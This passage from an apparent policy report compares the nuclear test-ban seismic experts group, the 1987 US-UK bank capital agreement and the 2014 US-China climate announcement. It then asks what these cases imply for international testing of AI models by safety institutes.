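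The Group's task was to design an international exchange of seismic data. It had no say over whether governments should ban tests, so the nuclear powers found it easy to accept. In 1977 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began another round of private talks on a complete ban, and the other members of the Geneva committee resented having to wait for the results.

Their complaints appear in the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting* (1980). Venezuela's delegate said that some members were trying to confine the committee to the experts' work so that it could not discuss the treaty itself. Nigeria's delegate doubted that France and China, the two nuclear powers outside the talks, would accept a treaty that others had written. The three negotiating powers welcomed other countries' scientists but kept their diplomats out of the talks. They praised the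 Group and promised that its advice would greatly influence how they exchanged data, but the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* shows that in September 1980 Washington still found a committee working group on the ban unacceptable.

The private talks collapsed in 1980. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization, blames changes of government in the United States and Britain. The Group carried on because its mandate came from the wider conference, and over the next two decades it ran three worldwide tests of its system.

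| Test | Stations | Countries | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 | 37 | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1991 | 60 | 34 | The same three, plus Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 133 by the end | 60 by the end | Arlington |

This required political support as well as good methods. Until the mid-1980s the Soviet Union wanted to move slowly. In July 1986, a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador proposed that countries exchange full recordings of seismic signals, not just summary measurements. The last test also depended on American money, since the centre in Arlington cost about $30 million a year.

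When negotiations on a complete ban finally began in 1994, the Group had a working system to offer. The treaty of 1996 provides for 50 primary seismic stations, and the negotiators took most of them from the Group's third test. The treaty also gave national experts a permanent role, because an international centre collects and analyses the data but each government has to judge for itself whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. Norway gave that work to NORSAR.

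NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports 187 signatories, but the treaty has still not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, some of which have refused or delayed. The monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

The 1963 treaty did little to bring this about. It left a technical problem unsolved, and Sweden took that problem to a forum where the three powers could not simply end the work when their own talks failed. The Group was created 13 years after the treaty, and another 20 years passed before its design became part of a treaty. A complete ban in 1963, with international monitoring, would have given the seismologists a role much sooner.

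### The 1987 accord on bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After two bank failures in 1974, central bank governors set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from the main financial centres could exchange information. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) describes the committee's slow progress on capital. In 1984 Paul Volcker, who led the US Federal Reserve, suggested a common minimum to the governors, and they rejected it. The committee continued to compare banks under several definitions of capital.

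On 8 January 1987 the American and British authorities announced that they had agreed on their own capital adequacy system. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) says that the discussions took three months and presents the agreement as a response to demands from international banks. Amrein adds another motive, the US Congress's fear that tighter rules at home would put American banks at a disadvantage, especially against Japanese banks, which held much less capital.

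The system weighted each asset by its risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full, while a short-term $100 loan to another bank counted as $25. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) expressed the hope that other countries would follow. Japan joined later that year. Amrein calls the agreement a fait accompli that bypassed the Basel Committee and then greatly sped up its negotiations. The committee's supervisors agreed on a common framework in December 1987, and the governors adopted it as the Basel Accord in 1988.

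Comparing the two texts helps to show how much the two countries dictated.

| Point | US-UK proposal, January 1987 | Basel Accord, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by risk | Five classes | Five classes |
| Commitments off the balance sheet | Included | Included |
| Subordinated debt with a fixed term | Outside the main measure of capital | Allowed as supplementary capital |
| Hidden reserves | Part of the main measure for some British banks | Allowed as supplementary capital |

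The accord kept the outline but changed the definition of capital to suit other countries' traditions. Swiss banks, for example, had counted hidden reserves towards their requirements since 1961. The accord let supplementary items make up as much as half of the required capital.

The American and British regulators imposed a timetable on the Basel Committee, but much of what they brought to it came from earlier technical work in Europe. In the 1970s an advisory committee of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, had already proposed weighting assets at 0, 20 or 100% according to risk. Several people sat on two or three of the committees that dealt with capital, so ideas moved easily between them.

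Historians disagree about how the committee settled on the accord's minimum capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets. Charles Goodhart argues that the figure "emerged naturally" because most banks already had between 7 and 10%. Alexis Drach emphasises the calculations the committee had been running since 1984, and earlier suggestions of 10% and then 9%. In Drach's account, both the committee's analysis and bargaining mattered more than in Goodhart's. French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels under discussion, and British and American banks could reach them only by counting subordinated debt.

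The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision came out of the episode stronger. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* reports that more than 100 countries adopted the accord, but expresses doubt that the rules made banking safer, because banks found ways to take more risk without holding more capital. The committee also kept control of its standard, and ten years later it had a working party review the accord's effects before it began work on amendments.

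The EEC's advisory committee did worse, and its loss of influence is the clearest in the three cases. Its experts had helped to develop the idea behind the Basel Accord. But when the EEC passed its own laws on bank capital in 1989, it mostly copied the Accord and did not build directly on the committee's proposals.

It is hard to know whether the Basel Committee would eventually have agreed on a framework without the bilateral deal. It had already worked on the subject for more than two years without an agreement, and it reached one 11 months after the two countries announced their deal, so they at least sped up the process.

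### The 2014 climate announcement

CSIS's *Key Takeaways from Today's U.S.-China Climate Announcement* summarises the climate targets that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Beijing in November 2014. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's emissions would peak around 2030, when about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources. In December 2015, governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

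Many observers expected the announcement to help. Perciasepe (2014), in *Bob Perciasepe’s statement on US-China climate announcement*, admitted that the targets might disappoint but thought they greatly improved the odds of a global deal. The National Law Review's *The Road to Paris 2015* predicted that smaller emitters would find it harder to refuse similar commitments. These forecasts date from the weeks after the announcement, and the success of the Paris conference doesn't prove them right. The EU had set its 2030 target in October 2014, before the announcement.

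The evidence is better for what the two countries did after Paris. The agreement could take effect only once at least 55 countries with 55% of the world's emissions had joined, and the United States and China accounted for about 38%. They joined at the same time in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force two months later. China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021) also says their joint statements played a significant part in bringing it into force early. The United States has since left the agreement twice, but the agreement has outlasted the two countries' partnership.

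A harsher view is that the announcement set a weak design for everyone else. Once the two largest emitters had chosen their own targets, no other government could easily demand binding cuts. The two also wanted an agreement that took account of "differing national circumstances" (IISD, 2014), and the Paris text adopted almost the same phrase.

But Washington and Beijing did not invent the voluntary design, though they probably made it harder to reverse. At a UN conference in Warsaw in November 2013, governments had already invited one another to prepare "nationally determined" contributions. The Asia Society's *How U.S.-China Cooperation Spurred Global Momentum on Climate Change* even suggests that influence ran the other way, with more flexible international diplomacy emboldening the two countries. A stricter treaty would also have needed approval from the US Senate, which the Republicans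 had just won.

The closest equivalent to a safety institute in this case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had been assessing the science since 1988. The two powers' announcement didn't change the panel's workload, but the Paris conference added to it by requesting a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, which the panel published in 2018. Voluntary targets also created a need for outsiders to add up the promises and compare the total with the agreed goal. That need came from the multilateral agreement, which the two powers had made more likely.

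### Where the comparisons with AI break down

NORSAR could record a Soviet explosion without Moscow's permission. According to a review by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, researchers later checked the array's data against American and Soviet test records and found that the array had registered every explosion. A closed AI model sends out no signal that outsiders can record, so AISI needs the developer's permission to test one.

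Norway could also offer Washington an array on suitable rock near the Soviet test sites, which the United States could not build at home. AISI's main asset, by contrast, is its staff, whom an American agency or company could try to hire. On-site inspection, in which inspectors enter a country to look for evidence, is the part of the test ban that most resembles model testing. An inspection requires 30 votes on a council of 51 states and cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so none has taken place under the treaty.

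The seismologists also had more time. The design the Group published in 1978 was still the basis of the monitoring system two decades later, because earthquakes and explosions had not changed. If AI testers took 20 years to agree on a system, they would be measuring abilities that every model had long since acquired.

Bank supervisors had legal powers that most safety institutes lack. They already received banks' accounts and could punish a bank that held too little capital. The American and British authorities also oversaw New York and London, where any large foreign bank would want to do business. Among the institutes' governments, only the EU has anything similar.

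The United States and Britain were also members of the committee they bypassed, so they had an obvious place to bring their agreement afterwards. China is outside the network of safety institutes, so Washington and Beijing would probably take a common test elsewhere, and the institutes would have less control over what happened to it. The close alliance between Britain and the United States probably also helped their regulators agree in only three months.

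In climate policy, every country has emissions to cut, so even a small state has something to offer in negotiations. Canada and Singapore have few or no frontier AI models that they could offer to limit. Outsiders can also estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use and from satellite measurements, even if its government doesn't cooperate. They have no comparable way to estimate what an unreleased AI model can do.
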